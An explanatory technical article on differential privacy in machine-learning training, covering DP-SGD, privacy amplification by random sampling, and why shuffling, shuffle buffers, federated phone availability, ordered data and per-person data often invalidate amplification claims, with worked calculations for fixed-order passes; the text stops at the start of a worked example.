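# Why privacy amplification by sampling or shuffling is often unavailable in differentially private training, and what its loss costs

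## Differential privacy, noisy gradient descent and the benefit of random batches

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person's data. It applies to computations that include deliberate randomness, usually added noise. The definition compares running the computation on a dataset with and without a given record. If the distribution of outputs is nearly the same in both cases, someone who sees an output can't tell with much confidence whether the record was there. The US Census Bureau, Google and Apple have all used differential privacy for statistics about people. In machine learning, the output is a trained model, which can reveal its training data. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers have extracted exact copies of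 training data from production language models just by querying them.

The standard way to train a model under this limit is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent improves a model in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of training examples. DP-SGD also caps each example's influence on a step and adds noise. The noise reduces the model's accuracy, so a trainer wants to add as little as the guarantee allows. Choosing each batch by a secret random draw greatly reduces the amount of noise needed, an effect called privacy amplification, but many real training systems do not choose their batches that way.

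### The definition and its observer

A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness, with the data treated as fixed. Smaller ε and δ mean more privacy. δ allows the e^ε bound on the ratio to fail for rare outputs. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) recommend keeping δ below 1/N, where N is the number of examples, because an algorithm that published one randomly chosen record in full would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/N.

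Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, interpret the definition as a limit on how well a statistical test can work. An observer sees the output and tries to tell whether it came from D or D′. If the observer accepts a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of a correct detection is at most e^ε·α + δ. With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-alarm rate of 5%, that chance is at most 13.6%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

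The guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so it in effect assumes an observer who already knows every record but one and has a single yes-or-no question left to answer about that record. This is a strong assumption, which Abadi and colleagues defend on practical grounds. A model that runs on phones exposes its parameters to anyone who inspects them, and where the public supplies the training data, an attacker may have written some or even all of the other records. A guarantee that relied on the observer not knowing those records would also fail if they leaked. The observer does not know the noise or, if the batches are random, which records were drawn for each batch.

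### What counts as a neighbour

Three definitions of neighbouring datasets are common. Under add/remove adjacency, D′ is D with one example added or removed, which fits the case of a person who asks to opt out of training. Replace-one adjacency swaps one example for any other. Zero-out adjacency replaces one example with a blank whose gradient is always zero.

In a sum of one-dimensional gradients, each between −1 and 1, replacing an example can turn a 1 into a −1 and move the sum by 2, while zeroing it out moves the sum by at most 1. This largest possible change is called the sensitivity of the sum. Pillutla and colleagues conclude that the same noise gives a privacy parameter twice as large under replace-one as under zero-out, so comparing two reported guarantees requires knowing which notion each one uses.

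Comparisons between batching schemes depend on zero-out adjacency. Under add/remove adjacency the two datasets differ in size, so N must also be kept private. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) points out a further problem: a pipeline that cuts exactly N examples into equal batches cannot run on both datasets. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the blank record into this setting to keep the meaning of add/remove while holding N constant. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) uses the same device to compare random sampling with shuffling on equal terms.

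A separate choice is whether the protected record is one training example or everything one user contributed. The mathematics is the same for both, but if a person has written a thousand similar messages, hiding one of them does little to protect that person.

### Gaussian noise and the number μ

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise to every coordinate of a numerical result. The noise has standard deviation σ times the sensitivity, where σ is called the noise multiplier. On two neighbouring datasets, the outputs then follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and with means at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. Telling the datasets apart is therefore at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(1/σ, 1) with a single draw.

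Dong and colleagues call an algorithm μ-GDP (Gaussian differentially private) if telling its outputs on neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with one draw. The Gaussian mechanism has μ = 1/σ. An observer who balances false alarms against misses is wrong 40% of the time at μ = 0.5, 31% at μ = 1, 7% at μ = 3 and about 0.1% at μ = 6; pure guessing is wrong half the time. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private. Pillutla and colleagues are a little more lenient about 1.

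An exact formula, with Φ for the standard normal distribution function, converts μ into the older parameters:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

For μ = 1, it gives δ ≈ 0.13 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ at ε ≈ 4.4. Both pairs describe the same mechanism, so ε without its δ gives very little information about the privacy guarantee.

### One step of DP-SGD

A model has a vector of parameters θ, and a loss function measures its error on an example. The gradient of the loss points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so training moves θ in the opposite direction. One step of DP-SGD works as follows.

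1. Compute the gradient separately for each example in the batch.
2. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length ζ, by multiplying it by min(1, ζ/‖g‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σζ to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size B, multiply by a learning rate η and subtract the result from θ.

Suppose ζ = 1 and the batch has two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0). The first has length 5, so it is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), and the second is unchanged. Their sum is (0.9, 0.8). With σ = 2, each coordinate receives noise of standard deviation 2, more than twice the size of either coordinate of the sum. The sum grows with the batch while the noise stays the same size, so private training benefits from large batches. The image-classification experiments that Pillutla and colleagues discuss use batches of 500 in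 one case and 65,536 in another.

Clipping bounds the sensitivity of the sum, which a single odd example could otherwise move arbitrarily far. Blanking out one example moves the clipped sum by at most ζ, so a step that uses the example is 1/σ-GDP. Each example's gradient has to be clipped separately before summing, which is slow. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, measured a 200-fold slowdown from a naive implementation on a three-layer network.

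Abadi and colleagues considered training normally and adding noise only to the finished parameters, instead of adding it at every step. But nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise scaled to the worst case would ruin the model. Adding noise to the gradients avoids this problem because of a property called post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is at least as private. The model is computed from the noisy gradients, so the guarantee covers the final model, every intermediate version and the noisy gradients themselves.

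### How the cost of many steps adds up

Training takes many steps, and each one that uses an example reveals a little more about it. Composition is the accounting of this accumulation. For GDP the rule is exact: mechanisms with parameters μ₁, μ₂, …, μₙ together satisfy μ-GDP with

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₙ²).

Each step shifts the centre of an independent bell curve along its own perpendicular axis, so by Pythagoras' theorem the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. This holds even though later gradients depend on earlier noisy ones. If training uses an example at four known steps with σ = 2, each step has μ = 0.5 and the total is √(4 × 0.25) = 1. Steps that do not use the example add nothing to its total. The crudest rule for (ε, δ) adds up the ε values, so four steps have four times the ε of one, whereas under GDP they have twice the μ.

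### Why a random batch needs less noise

The training program can choose each batch at random. In Poisson sampling, each example enters each batch independently with probability p = B/N, so B is the expected batch size and the actual size varies from step to step. With p = 0.01, a given example is absent from 99 steps in 100 on average, and the output at those steps contains no information about it. Because the observer does not know which steps include the example, they have to look for a faint shift that is absent from most steps.

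The size of the benefit follows from a short calculation. Let D contain the example and let D′ have a blank in its place. Write Q for the distribution of the step's output when the example stays out of the batch, and P for the distribution when it is in. On D′ the output always follows Q, since a blank adds nothing. On D it follows P with probability p and Q otherwise. If the step is (ε, δ)-private for an example known to be in the batch, then P(S) ≤ e^ε·Q(S) + δ, and so

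Pr[M(D) ∈ S] = (1 − p)·Q(S) + p·P(S) ≤ (1 + p(e^ε − 1))·Q(S) + pδ.

That is the definition of differential privacy again, with new parameters:

ε′ = log(1 + p(e^ε − 1)), δ′ = pδ.

The inequality in the other direction holds with the same constants, but proving it takes more algebra. Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi (2018) prove the result in *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* and show that it is tight. Some mechanisms attain the bound, so no better formula can hold for all of them.

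For ε = 1 and p = 0.01, ε′ = log(1 + 0.01(e − 1)) ≈ 0.0170. Sampling therefore reduces the step's ε by a factor of about 59 and its δ by a factor of 100. How much sampling helps depends heavily on the initial ε.

| ε of the step, example known to be in the batch | ε′ with p = 0.01 | ε divided by ε′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00105 | 95 |
| 1 | 0.0170 | 59 |
| 5 | 0.906 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.40 | 1.9 |

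When ε is small, e^ε − 1 is close to ε and the formula reduces to ε′ ≈ pε, so sampling with p = 0.01 divides the privacy loss by almost 100. When ε is large, the term p·e^ε dominates and ε′ ≈ ε − log(1/p). For the same p, that subtracts only about 4.6 from ε, however large ε is. Sampling therefore strengthens the privacy that noise already provides, but does little for a step with hardly any noise.

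The gain from sampling is smaller over a whole training run than in a single step. Abadi and colleagues give an example with p = 0.01, σ = 4 and n = 10,000 steps, which makes k = 100 passes over the data on average. Their accounting method yields ε ≈ 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. (An older composition theorem gives 9.34 for the same run, so the accounting method matters too.) If the observer had known which 100 steps used a given example, μ would have been √100/4 = 2.5, which the conversion formula turns into ε ≈ 13.2. Random batches therefore reduce ε about tenfold here, although p is one hundredth. Sampling multiplies the privacy loss of each step by about p, but the example now incurs a loss at all 10,000 steps, since it might have been in any of them. The squares of these losses add, so a hundred times as many steps makes the total loss ten times as large, and the net factor is about √p.

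### Five ways to form batches

Poisson sampling is only one of the schemes in use. With N = 4 examples, numbered 1 to 4, a batch size of B = 2 and k = 2 passes, each pass has b = N/B = 2 steps, for n = 4 steps in all. The last column counts the possible participation patterns of example 1, which are the sets of steps in which training might have used it.

| Scheme | Rule | A possible run | Patterns for example 1 |
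|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson sampling | Every example enters every batch independently with probability p = 1/2 | {1, 3}, { }, {2, 3, 4}, {1} | 16 |
| Fixed-size sampling | Every step draws a fresh random pair from all four | {1, 4}, {2, 4}, {1, 4}, {1, 3} | 16 |
| Shuffling before every pass | A new random order for each pass, cut into pairs | {3, 1}, {4, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 4} | 4 |
| Shuffling once | One random order, which every pass repeats | {3, 1}, {4, 2}, {3, 1}, {4, 2} | 2 |
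| Fixed-order passes | The stored order, which every pass repeats | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 1 |

In general, the number of patterns is 2ⁿ for both kinds of sampling, bᵏ for shuffling before every pass, b for shuffling once, and 1 for fixed-order passes. With only one pattern, there is nothing to guess and so no amplification. The count is only a rough guide, though. In the first two rows, example 1 has the same 16 equally likely patterns, but under fixed-size sampling its presence pushes another example out of the batch. The sampling scheme therefore has to suit the adjacency notion. Balle and colleagues obtain the same amplification formula for Poisson sampling under add/remove adjacency and for fixed-size sampling under replace-one, with p = B/N in both cases. Their bound for Poisson sampling under replace-one is cumbersome.

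The phrase "sampling without replacement" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Balle and colleagues use it to mean that no example occurs twice within one batch, while every step draws afresh from the whole dataset. Other authors use it for a shuffled pass, in which a used example cannot come up again until the next pass. The published formula applies only to the first kind of sampling.

This gap between analysis and practice has existed since the method took its modern form. Abadi and colleagues formed their batches by permuting the data and splitting it into groups, but "for ease of analysis" they calculated the privacy as if they had used Poisson sampling.

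### What amplification needs

The short proof above rests on three conditions, and a training run that fails any one of them cannot use the formula.

Batches must come from a random draw with known probabilities, because the formula for ε′ depends on p. An upper bound on p is enough, since ε′ increases with p, but an unpredictable arrival order does not by itself provide one. Kairouz and colleagues describe the standard requirement as a perfectly uniform random subset at every step, which is hard to arrange when, for instance, the data are stored on phones that are online only at times their owners choose.

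The proof also assumes independence between examples and between steps. The calculation used the same Q for both datasets, which is valid for Poisson sampling because the rest of the batch does not depend on whether example 1 is in it. In a shuffled pass, it does. Suppose the observer has arranged for examples 2, 3 and 4 always to have gradient −1, while example 1 has gradient +1 or is blank. The batch without example 1 then sums to −2, and the batch with it sums to 0 or −1. If the noise is small, the observer recognises the −2, knows that example 1 is in the other batch, and can test that batch's sum without any uncertainty about sampling to amplify privacy. Chua and colleagues used this leak to argue against treating shuffled batches as Poisson samples for a single pass. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to several passes. The accounting also treats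 each step as a separate mechanism with its own draw and its own noise. Shuffling violates this assumption because an example missing from the first of two batches must be in the second. Correlating noise across steps violates it too.

Finally, the draws must stay hidden. Dong and colleagues stress that the subsampled mechanism does not release the sample it drew. If the observer learns that example 1 was in a particular batch, the mixture of P and Q becomes P, and the guarantee for that step returns from ε′ to ε. The observer may know every other record, the training code, σ and p, but the seed that selects the batches must be as secret as the seed that generates the noise.

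## Checking whether a training pipeline can claim amplification

Most DP-SGD libraries include a program that calculates ε, but it can't check how the training code formed its batches. It takes the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps n and the sampling probability p or, in some versions, the batch size and dataset size instead of p. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, points out that most of these programs assume Poisson sampling. A pipeline that reads its data in a fixed order also has a batch size, a dataset size and a number of steps, so the program returns an ε for it too, usually one that is much too low.

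Published papers don't always show whether a pipeline qualifies for amplification either. The audit in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* covered the settings of a 2022 paper, *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, which does not mention shuffling even though its code shuffles the data with PyTorch's standard loader. A reliable check requires tracing the data from storage to the optimizer and verifying that the draw stays random, independent and secret at every step.

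In 2021, Kairouz and colleagues described two main obstacles to amplification. With a large dataset, drawing a uniformly random batch at every step, or reshuffling before every pass, can require too much computation or engineering work. When the data are spread across many people's devices, random sampling or shuffling may be impossible because the set of available devices changes so much from one step to the next. Engineers have since found ways around much of the first obstacle. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) report in *Counting on Dummies* that recent large-scale private training of language models used Poisson sampling, modified to fit the hardware. The second obstacle remains. Two others can arise in any setting, because some data have to stay in time order and some guarantees have to cover people rather than single examples.

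### Reading from storage

To form a Poisson batch, a program draws a random set of positions in the dataset and fetches the example at each one. Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, works this way. Kong and Ribero (2024), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, explain that this works poorly for datasets of hundreds of millions of examples, because fetching scattered examples is fast if the whole dataset is in memory but can be orders of magnitude slower from disk.

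Large datasets usually sit in many files, or shards, and a loader reads each shard from start to finish. Suppose 100 million examples fill 1,000 equal shards and a batch has 1,000 examples. Each Poisson batch then needs data from a new random set of about 630 shards on average, while a sequential loader takes its whole batch from one short stretch of one shard.

In late 2024, Chua and colleagues knew of no one who had run DP-SGD with Poisson sampling on a massive dataset. Their solution was to prepare the batches in advance on many machines. Drawing a fresh fixed-size batch at every step doesn't help with storage, because the examples are just as scattered.

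Shuffling the whole dataset takes much less work. Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms*, note that it needs only one preprocessing pass, after which the loader can read the data sequentially. This is a large part of why shuffling is so common, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still treats it as the scheme that practical implementations use. But a shuffled pass lacks the independence that the Poisson formula requires, and its real privacy loss can be several times what the formula gives.

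### Shuffle buffers

Many pipelines that appear to shuffle the whole dataset shuffle only part of it at a time. A loader with a shuffle buffer reads the first K records into memory, outputs one at random, replaces it with the next record from the file, and repeats. The loader never has to hold more than the buffer in memory, but it only mixes records that are close together in the file.

With 100 million examples, as before, and batches of 1,000, one pass takes 100,000 steps. If the buffer holds 100,000 records, a record waits in it while about 100,000 others leave, on average, which takes about 100 steps. Someone who knows roughly where the record is in the file can therefore tell when training used it to within a few hundred steps, which is less than 1% of the pass.

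*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* measured the effect with a simpler buffer, which shuffles the first K records, cuts them into batches, and then moves on to the next K. The experiment trained a small network many times on 10,000 records in batches of 100, with and without a target record. An attacker tried to tell the two cases apart, and its error rates gave a lower bound on the true ε. The noise was set so that Poisson sampling would have given the ε in the first column.

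| ε under Poisson accounting | Measured, all 10,000 records shuffled | Measured, buffer of 1,000 | Measured, buffer of 100 (one batch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | about 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.12 | about 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 1.80 | 2.51 | about 3.1 |

A buffer of 100 records only reorders examples within a batch, which has no effect, so the last column is equivalent to training without shuffling. At a nominal ε of 0.1, training with a buffer of 1,000 records leaks at least three times as much as training with full shuffling. The differences between columns shrink further down the table, because with less noise even a full shuffle offers little protection. The tests assumed a strong attacker who controlled the gradient of one other record in every batch, but differential privacy has to hold against such attackers.

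A related mistake is to cut the file into batches before shuffling, which randomizes the order of the batches but not their contents. If the file is sorted so that the target's neighbours resemble each other and differ from everything else, an observer can recognize their batch and learn at which step the target was used. A search of public code on GitHub found about 10,800 files that shuffle first and 290 that batch first. The search covered ordinary, non-private training, but private pipelines often reuse such code. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* audited this variant at a nominal ε of 0.1 and measured an ε of 1.00.

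Loaders commonly shuffle the order of the shards as well, but this has a similar weakness because it moves thousands of neighbouring records together. Nobody has a formula for how much privacy the combination of shuffled shards and a buffer adds, even though a few batches would look random on inspection.

### Batches of constant size

Even with instant access to every example, Poisson sampling produces batches of different sizes. With N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.001, the average batch has 1,000 examples and the standard deviation is about 32, so consecutive batches almost never have the same size.

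Varying batch sizes cause problems for the software, though not for the mathematics. Machine-learning frameworks such as JAX and TensorFlow translate a training step into optimised code for inputs of a particular shape. Chua and colleagues note that when the shape changes, JAX recompiles the step and TensorFlow traces it again. Google's TPU chips can only run operations with fixed input and output shapes. A naive Poisson sampler could therefore trigger a recompilation at almost every step, while reading the data sequentially gives the same shape every time.

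Drawing a random batch of exactly B examples at every step solves the problem of varying batch shapes and keeps a proven amplification formula, but that formula is for the more demanding replace-one adjacency. Engineers can also keep Poisson sampling, pad small batches with blanks and drop examples from batches that are too large. Dropping examples changes the guarantee and needs its own accounting. A reviewer should check for this step in particular, because a data loader may drop the surplus even if the configuration doesn't mention it.

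### Phones that decide when to take part

In federated learning, a server trains a model on data that stay on people's phones. At each step the server sends the current model to some phones, each phone computes an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates. The random draw is a draw of phones, as Capano and colleagues point out, so p is the probability that a given phone takes part in a given step. *How to DP-fy ML* includes a line that samples users at random in its pseudocode for federated training, and describes this as challenging in a comment beside the line.

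The server can only choose among phones that are available. According to Pillutla and colleagues, industrial systems usually require a phone to be idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. Most phones meet these conditions at night, so availability follows the time of day, and a random sample of the available phones is not a random sample of all phones.

Suppose a million phones are enrolled and the server wants 1,000 per step, so the nominal sampling probability p is 0.001. If 400,000 phones are available at three in the morning and 20,000 at midday, the actual probabilities are 0.0025 and 0.05. For a step with ε = 1, the amplification formula gives ε′ ≈ 0.0017 at the nominal rate and 0.082 at the midday rate, which is almost 50 times as large. A night-shift worker whose phone charges at midday would get the weaker protection every day, and the published ε would not reflect it.

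The server could still rely on an upper bound on p if it skipped every step at which fewer than a minimum number of phones were available. Pillutla and colleagues consider both shuffling and precise uniform sampling of phones complex to arrange and hard to verify.

Phones can also do the randomising themselves. In a method called Random Check-Ins, each phone picks a random step from the period in which it is available. Kairouz and colleagues object that the phone may then have to keep track of how many steps the server completes during that period. Steps don't take a fixed amount of time, so a phone that is free from midnight to six does not know whether the server will complete 50 steps or 500.

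Amplification also depends on keeping the sample secret. Feldman and colleagues point out that published amplification results assume nobody sees the size of a batch. This assumption is usually safe in a data centre with a trusted operator, but a federated server can count the messages it combines, and so can anyone watching the network traffic. The usual analysis no longer applies once the count is visible, although Feldman and colleagues show how random dummy messages can restore amplification. If the server can also see which phones are connecting, it knows which ones were sampled, and empty dummy messages can't hide that. Amplification then protects a phone's owner only against people who can see the model but not the connections.

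The same issue comes up when several servers train jointly on encrypted data. In Capano and colleagues' experiments, one server drew the Poisson sample and sent the positions to the others. That server can identify the examples in every batch, so the amplified guarantee can't cover what the trained model reveals to it. They mention that each data owner could instead sample its own data at every step, but this needs additional rounds of communication.

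A phone can reliably record the last step in which it took part and wait at least s steps before joining again, where s is the minimum separation. Pillutla and colleagues recommend this rule because it never requires a phone to be online at a particular moment. The rule doesn't hide anything, so it gives no amplification, but it limits the possible participation patterns. This limit is useful for training with correlated noise, which partly cancels the noise that earlier steps added. Google used correlated noise, without relying on sampling, for the Spanish next-word model in its phone keyboard. *How to DP-fy ML* gives that model's guarantee as ε = 8.9 for all the data on one device. Google then launched about twenty more language models for the same keyboard, also with formal guarantees.

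### Data that have to stay in order

Random batches are sometimes possible but would defeat the purpose of training. Pillutla and colleagues give examples where the data distribution drifts. Discussions on a social network follow the news, and hospital records change when a new disease appears or treatment improves. The model can also cause the drift. If a bank uses a model to predict who will default on a loan, applicants learn which facts raise their scores and change what they report. In these cases the model should learn from recent data and forget old data, but a batch drawn at random from the last five years mixes the two.

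Online learning is stricter still, because a program can't sample from examples that don't exist yet. At step t, the model makes a prediction about example t before seeing it, and then learns from it. Kairouz and colleagues measure success by regret, the average loss of these predictions minus that of a single model chosen with hindsight. In the hardest version of the problem, an adversary chooses each example after seeing the model's earlier outputs, so the data depend on the order of training.

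The order is often also public. Anyone who knows which week a patient was in hospital knows roughly which steps used that patient's record. A single training pass through such a stream is 1/σ-GDP, because each record is used at only one step and that step is 1/σ-GDP. But without amplification, the noise can't be reduced, and *How to DP-fy ML* describes the resulting guarantees of DP-SGD as weak.

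Sampling from a recent window is a partial solution. If a million records arrive every day and each batch is a Poisson sample of 1,000 from the last day's records, each record's sampling probability p is 0.001 while it stays in the window. Sampling from a whole year of records would make p 365 times smaller, but each record would also stay eligible for 365 times as many steps. The standard analysis covers this sampling if the noise is independent across steps. Pillutla and colleagues list amplification under a sliding window as an open question for correlated noise.

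### Sampling examples does not sample people

A pipeline can do everything right for examples and still have no amplification for the people who contributed them. The proof of amplification depends on the protected record being absent from most batches. If one person contributed m examples and each enters a batch independently with probability p, the person is absent from the batch with probability (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.01:

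| Examples from one person | Share of batches with at least one of them | Average number per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |

Someone with a thousand messages in the dataset is in practically every batch, so sampling doesn't hide them. Clipping limits each example's gradient to length ζ, but ten of that person's examples in the same batch can move the sum by up to 10ζ, so noise set for one example is too small.

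The remedy is to treat each person, instead of each example, as the unit throughout. The program groups the examples by person, samples people at random, computes one update from each sampled person's data and clips that update as a whole. Pillutla and colleagues describe this change, which considerably affects storage. One person's messages may be scattered over many shards, so the data must be regrouped before training, and the loader then needs random access to people instead of examples.

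Even a single pass over the data can use one person's data repeatedly. Suppose someone's 20 messages fall into 20 different batches. No example is used twice, so the run is 1/σ-GDP at the level of examples, but it is only √20/σ-GDP at the level of people, which is about 4.5 times as large. Pillutla and colleagues warn that an analysis for single participation no longer holds once any person's data appear at more than one step.

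The same problem is easy to miss in language model training, where software cuts long texts into rows of a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words). *How to DP-fy ML* explains that DP-SGD normally protects one such row. A document of 12,800 tokens in rows of 128 becomes 100 rows. By the table above, sampling rows with p = 0.01 puts part of that document in 63% of all batches. With longer rows, the same ε would protect more text, but the reported guarantee would not show this. Duplicates cause the same problem, because a text that occurs 100 times in the dataset has 100 chances to enter each batch.

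### Why passes in a fixed order leave nothing to amplify

The simplest loader reads the stored data from beginning to end and then starts again. Kong and Ribero call this the most commonly used variant of DP-SGD. With N = 1,000,000 records and a batch size of B = 1,000, a pass has b = 1,000 steps. The record at position 250,500 is in batch 251, so training uses it at steps 251, 1,251, 2,251 and so on.

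An observer who knows the order can ignore the 999 other steps of every pass and average the k outputs that contain the record. The noise in each output is independent, so averaging makes it √k times smaller. After 100 passes, the average has a tenth of the noise of a single step. The composition rule has the same √k factor, so the run is √k/σ-GDP, with no factor of p.

Keeping the order secret would not restore amplification, because an unpublished order is not a random draw with known probabilities. The order is also often easy to guess, since files tend to be sorted by date, customer number or region.

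If the data is shuffled only once, before the first pass, each record's batch is random but every pass reuses the same order. An observer who works out a record's batch in one pass therefore knows it for every pass. Each pass also adds evidence about that same batch, whereas Poisson sampling would randomly choose a new set of steps for the record in each pass.

The calculation above assumes that the observer sees every noisy gradient. If the trainer publishes only the final model, a stronger privacy guarantee may be possible. Kong and Ribero derive bounds for this case that hold for passes in a fixed order and don't require convex losses, but they do require smooth losses and small steps. This gain comes from hiding the intermediate models, so it is not amplification by sampling. But Chua and colleagues cite a result that, under Poisson sampling, hiding the intermediate models doesn't improve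 the general guarantee without further assumptions, for instance about the loss function.

### From pipeline to claim

Several random schemes other than Poisson sampling have their own amplification proofs. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) defines a family of schemes in which each example's participation pattern is drawn independently from the same distribution. The family includes Poisson sampling and schemes in which the number of times each example is used varies less. Shuffled batches lack this independence between examples.

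Random allocation keeps that independence and places less demand on storage. It assigns each example to one randomly chosen step of the pass, independently of the others. Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who call it balls-in-bins batching, point out that it needs no random access to the dataset. Their experiments used a variant with batches of constant size.

Another option is to divide the data into blocks and take a Poisson sample from one block at a time, in a fixed rotation. With ten blocks, each example is eligible at one step in ten and is sampled at that step with probability 10p. For independent noise, Pillutla and colleagues' analysis gives the same guarantee as an ordinary Poisson run with a tenth of the steps and ten times the sampling probability. The scheme also works with suitable correlated noise. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) analyses a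 more flexible scheme that has no fixed rotation and only requires a minimum number of steps between uses of the same example.

*How to DP-fy ML* recommends that the accounting match what the training code really does, and its table treats sampling that cannot be verified as no sampling. The table below does the same. If a pipeline fits more than one row, the weakest claim applies. "None" means no amplification by sampling, but the run may still have a valid guarantee if training limits how often it uses each example or person.

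| What the pipeline does | Amplification it may claim | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a Poisson sample from the whole dataset at every step | Full, under add/remove or zero-out adjacency | Draws and batch sizes stay secret, and no batch is cut short |
| Draws a fresh random batch of fixed size at every step | Full, under replace-one adjacency | Every step draws from the whole dataset again |
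| Draws a Poisson sample, then drops surplus examples or reveals batch sizes | Under a different analysis | The accounting includes the dropped examples or visible counts |
| Assigns each example independently to a random step of each pass | Under a different analysis | Examples don't compete for places in a batch |
| Takes Poisson samples from blocks in rotation or from a recent window | Under a different analysis | p is the probability within the block or window |
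| Combines random sampling with correlated noise | Under a different analysis | The proof covers this sampling scheme and this noise |
| Shuffles the whole dataset, once or before every pass | None from the Poisson formula; tight guarantees are unknown | The shuffle covers single examples, not ready-made batches |
| Uses a shuffle buffer, shuffles shards, or forms batches before shuffling | None | How far a record can move from its place in the file |
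| Repeats the stored order in every pass | None | The number of passes |
| Uses whichever phones are online | None | The limit on uses per phone and the minimum separation |
| Follows the order in which data arrive | None | Whether any person appears more than once |
| Samples examples at random but promises privacy for people | None for people | Whether the code draws and clips by person |

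## Calculating the privacy of repeated passes in a fixed order

A pipeline that can't claim amplification still has a valid guarantee, and for passes in a fixed order the calculation is short. With independent noise and zero-out adjacency, k passes are μ-GDP with

μ = √k/σ.

The dataset size, the batch size and p don't appear. Only the noise multiplier and the number of times training uses an example matter.

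### From one pass to k passes

One pass splits the data into b = N/B disjoint batches. Consider an example in batch 7. Step 7 is 1/σ-GDP, like any step of DP-SGD that uses the example. Steps 1 to 6 don't use the example. Steps 8 to b start from a model that the example has influenced, but only through the noisy output of step 7, so by post-processing they add no privacy loss. The whole pass therefore has the same guarantee as a single step, a rule that Kairouz and colleagues call parallel composition.

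Over k passes, training uses the example at k steps. Imagine the clipped gradient sums of all n steps written one below another as a single long list. Blanking out the example changes k entries of this list by at most ζ each, so the total change has length at most

√(ζ² + ζ² + … + ζ²) = ζ√k.

The whole run has sensitivity ζ√k, where ζ is the clipping norm. The noise has standard deviation σζ in every coordinate, so μ = ζ√k/(σζ) = √k/σ.

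For any given history of outputs, blanking out an example changes only the k entries to which it contributes. The analysis can fix this history because the observer sees every noisy output. Those outputs determine the model at every step, so the model and the other examples' gradients are the same under both datasets. If the history were not fixed, blanking out the example would change the model and therefore the other examples' gradients at later steps, so many more than k entries would differ.

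The formula can't be improved for an observer who sees every step. The averaging attack described earlier exactly reaches the formula's limit if the example's clipped gradient has length ζ and points in the same direction every time.

The derivation doesn't depend on which k steps use the example. It works for a sorted file, for an order that an attacker chose, and for phones that join whenever they like, provided that no example or phone takes part more than k times. There are two practical conditions:

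- The order must not depend on the contents of the examples. If the loader sorts texts by length, blanking one out can push others into different batches, and then more than k entries change.
- k is the largest number of uses, not the average. If training stops after ten and a half passes, it has used the examples at the front of the file eleven times, so k = 11.

Under replace-one adjacency, the sensitivity doubles and μ = 2√k/σ.

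### The corresponding formula for Poisson sampling

Poisson sampling has no exact formula this simple. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, derived an approximation for long training runs:

μ ≈ p√(n(e^{1/σ²} − 1)).

It becomes exact in the limit where n grows and p shrinks so that p√n approaches a constant.

The formula comes from adding up the evidence from each step. Let R be the likelihood of a step's output if the example is in the batch, divided by its likelihood if the example is not. The observer doesn't know whether the example was drawn, so the ratio they can use is 1 − p + pR. When the example is absent from the dataset, R has mean 1 and variance e^{1/σ²} − 1, so the evidence from one step has a standard deviation of p√(e^{1/σ²} − 1). Over n independent steps the variances add, and by the central limit theorem the total approaches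 a normal distribution, so the result takes the form of μ-GDP.

When σ is large, e^{1/σ²} − 1 is close to 1/σ², and the approximation reduces to p√n/σ. Substituting p = 1/b and n = kb gives √(k/b)/σ. Dividing the fixed-order value by this gives

(√k/σ) / (√(k/b)/σ) = √b = √(N/B).

With plenty of noise, giving up Poisson sampling multiplies μ by the square root of the number of steps per pass, regardless of the number of passes. With 100 steps per pass, the factor is 10. With 100 million examples in batches of 1,000, a pass takes 100,000 steps and the factor is about 316. Larger batches narrow the gap because each pass takes fewer steps. If every batch contains the whole dataset, the factor is 1, because both schemes use every example at every step.

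### A worked example

With N = 100,000 examples, a batch size of B = 1,000 and k = 10 passes, each pass has b = 100 steps, so n = 1,000 and p = 0.01.

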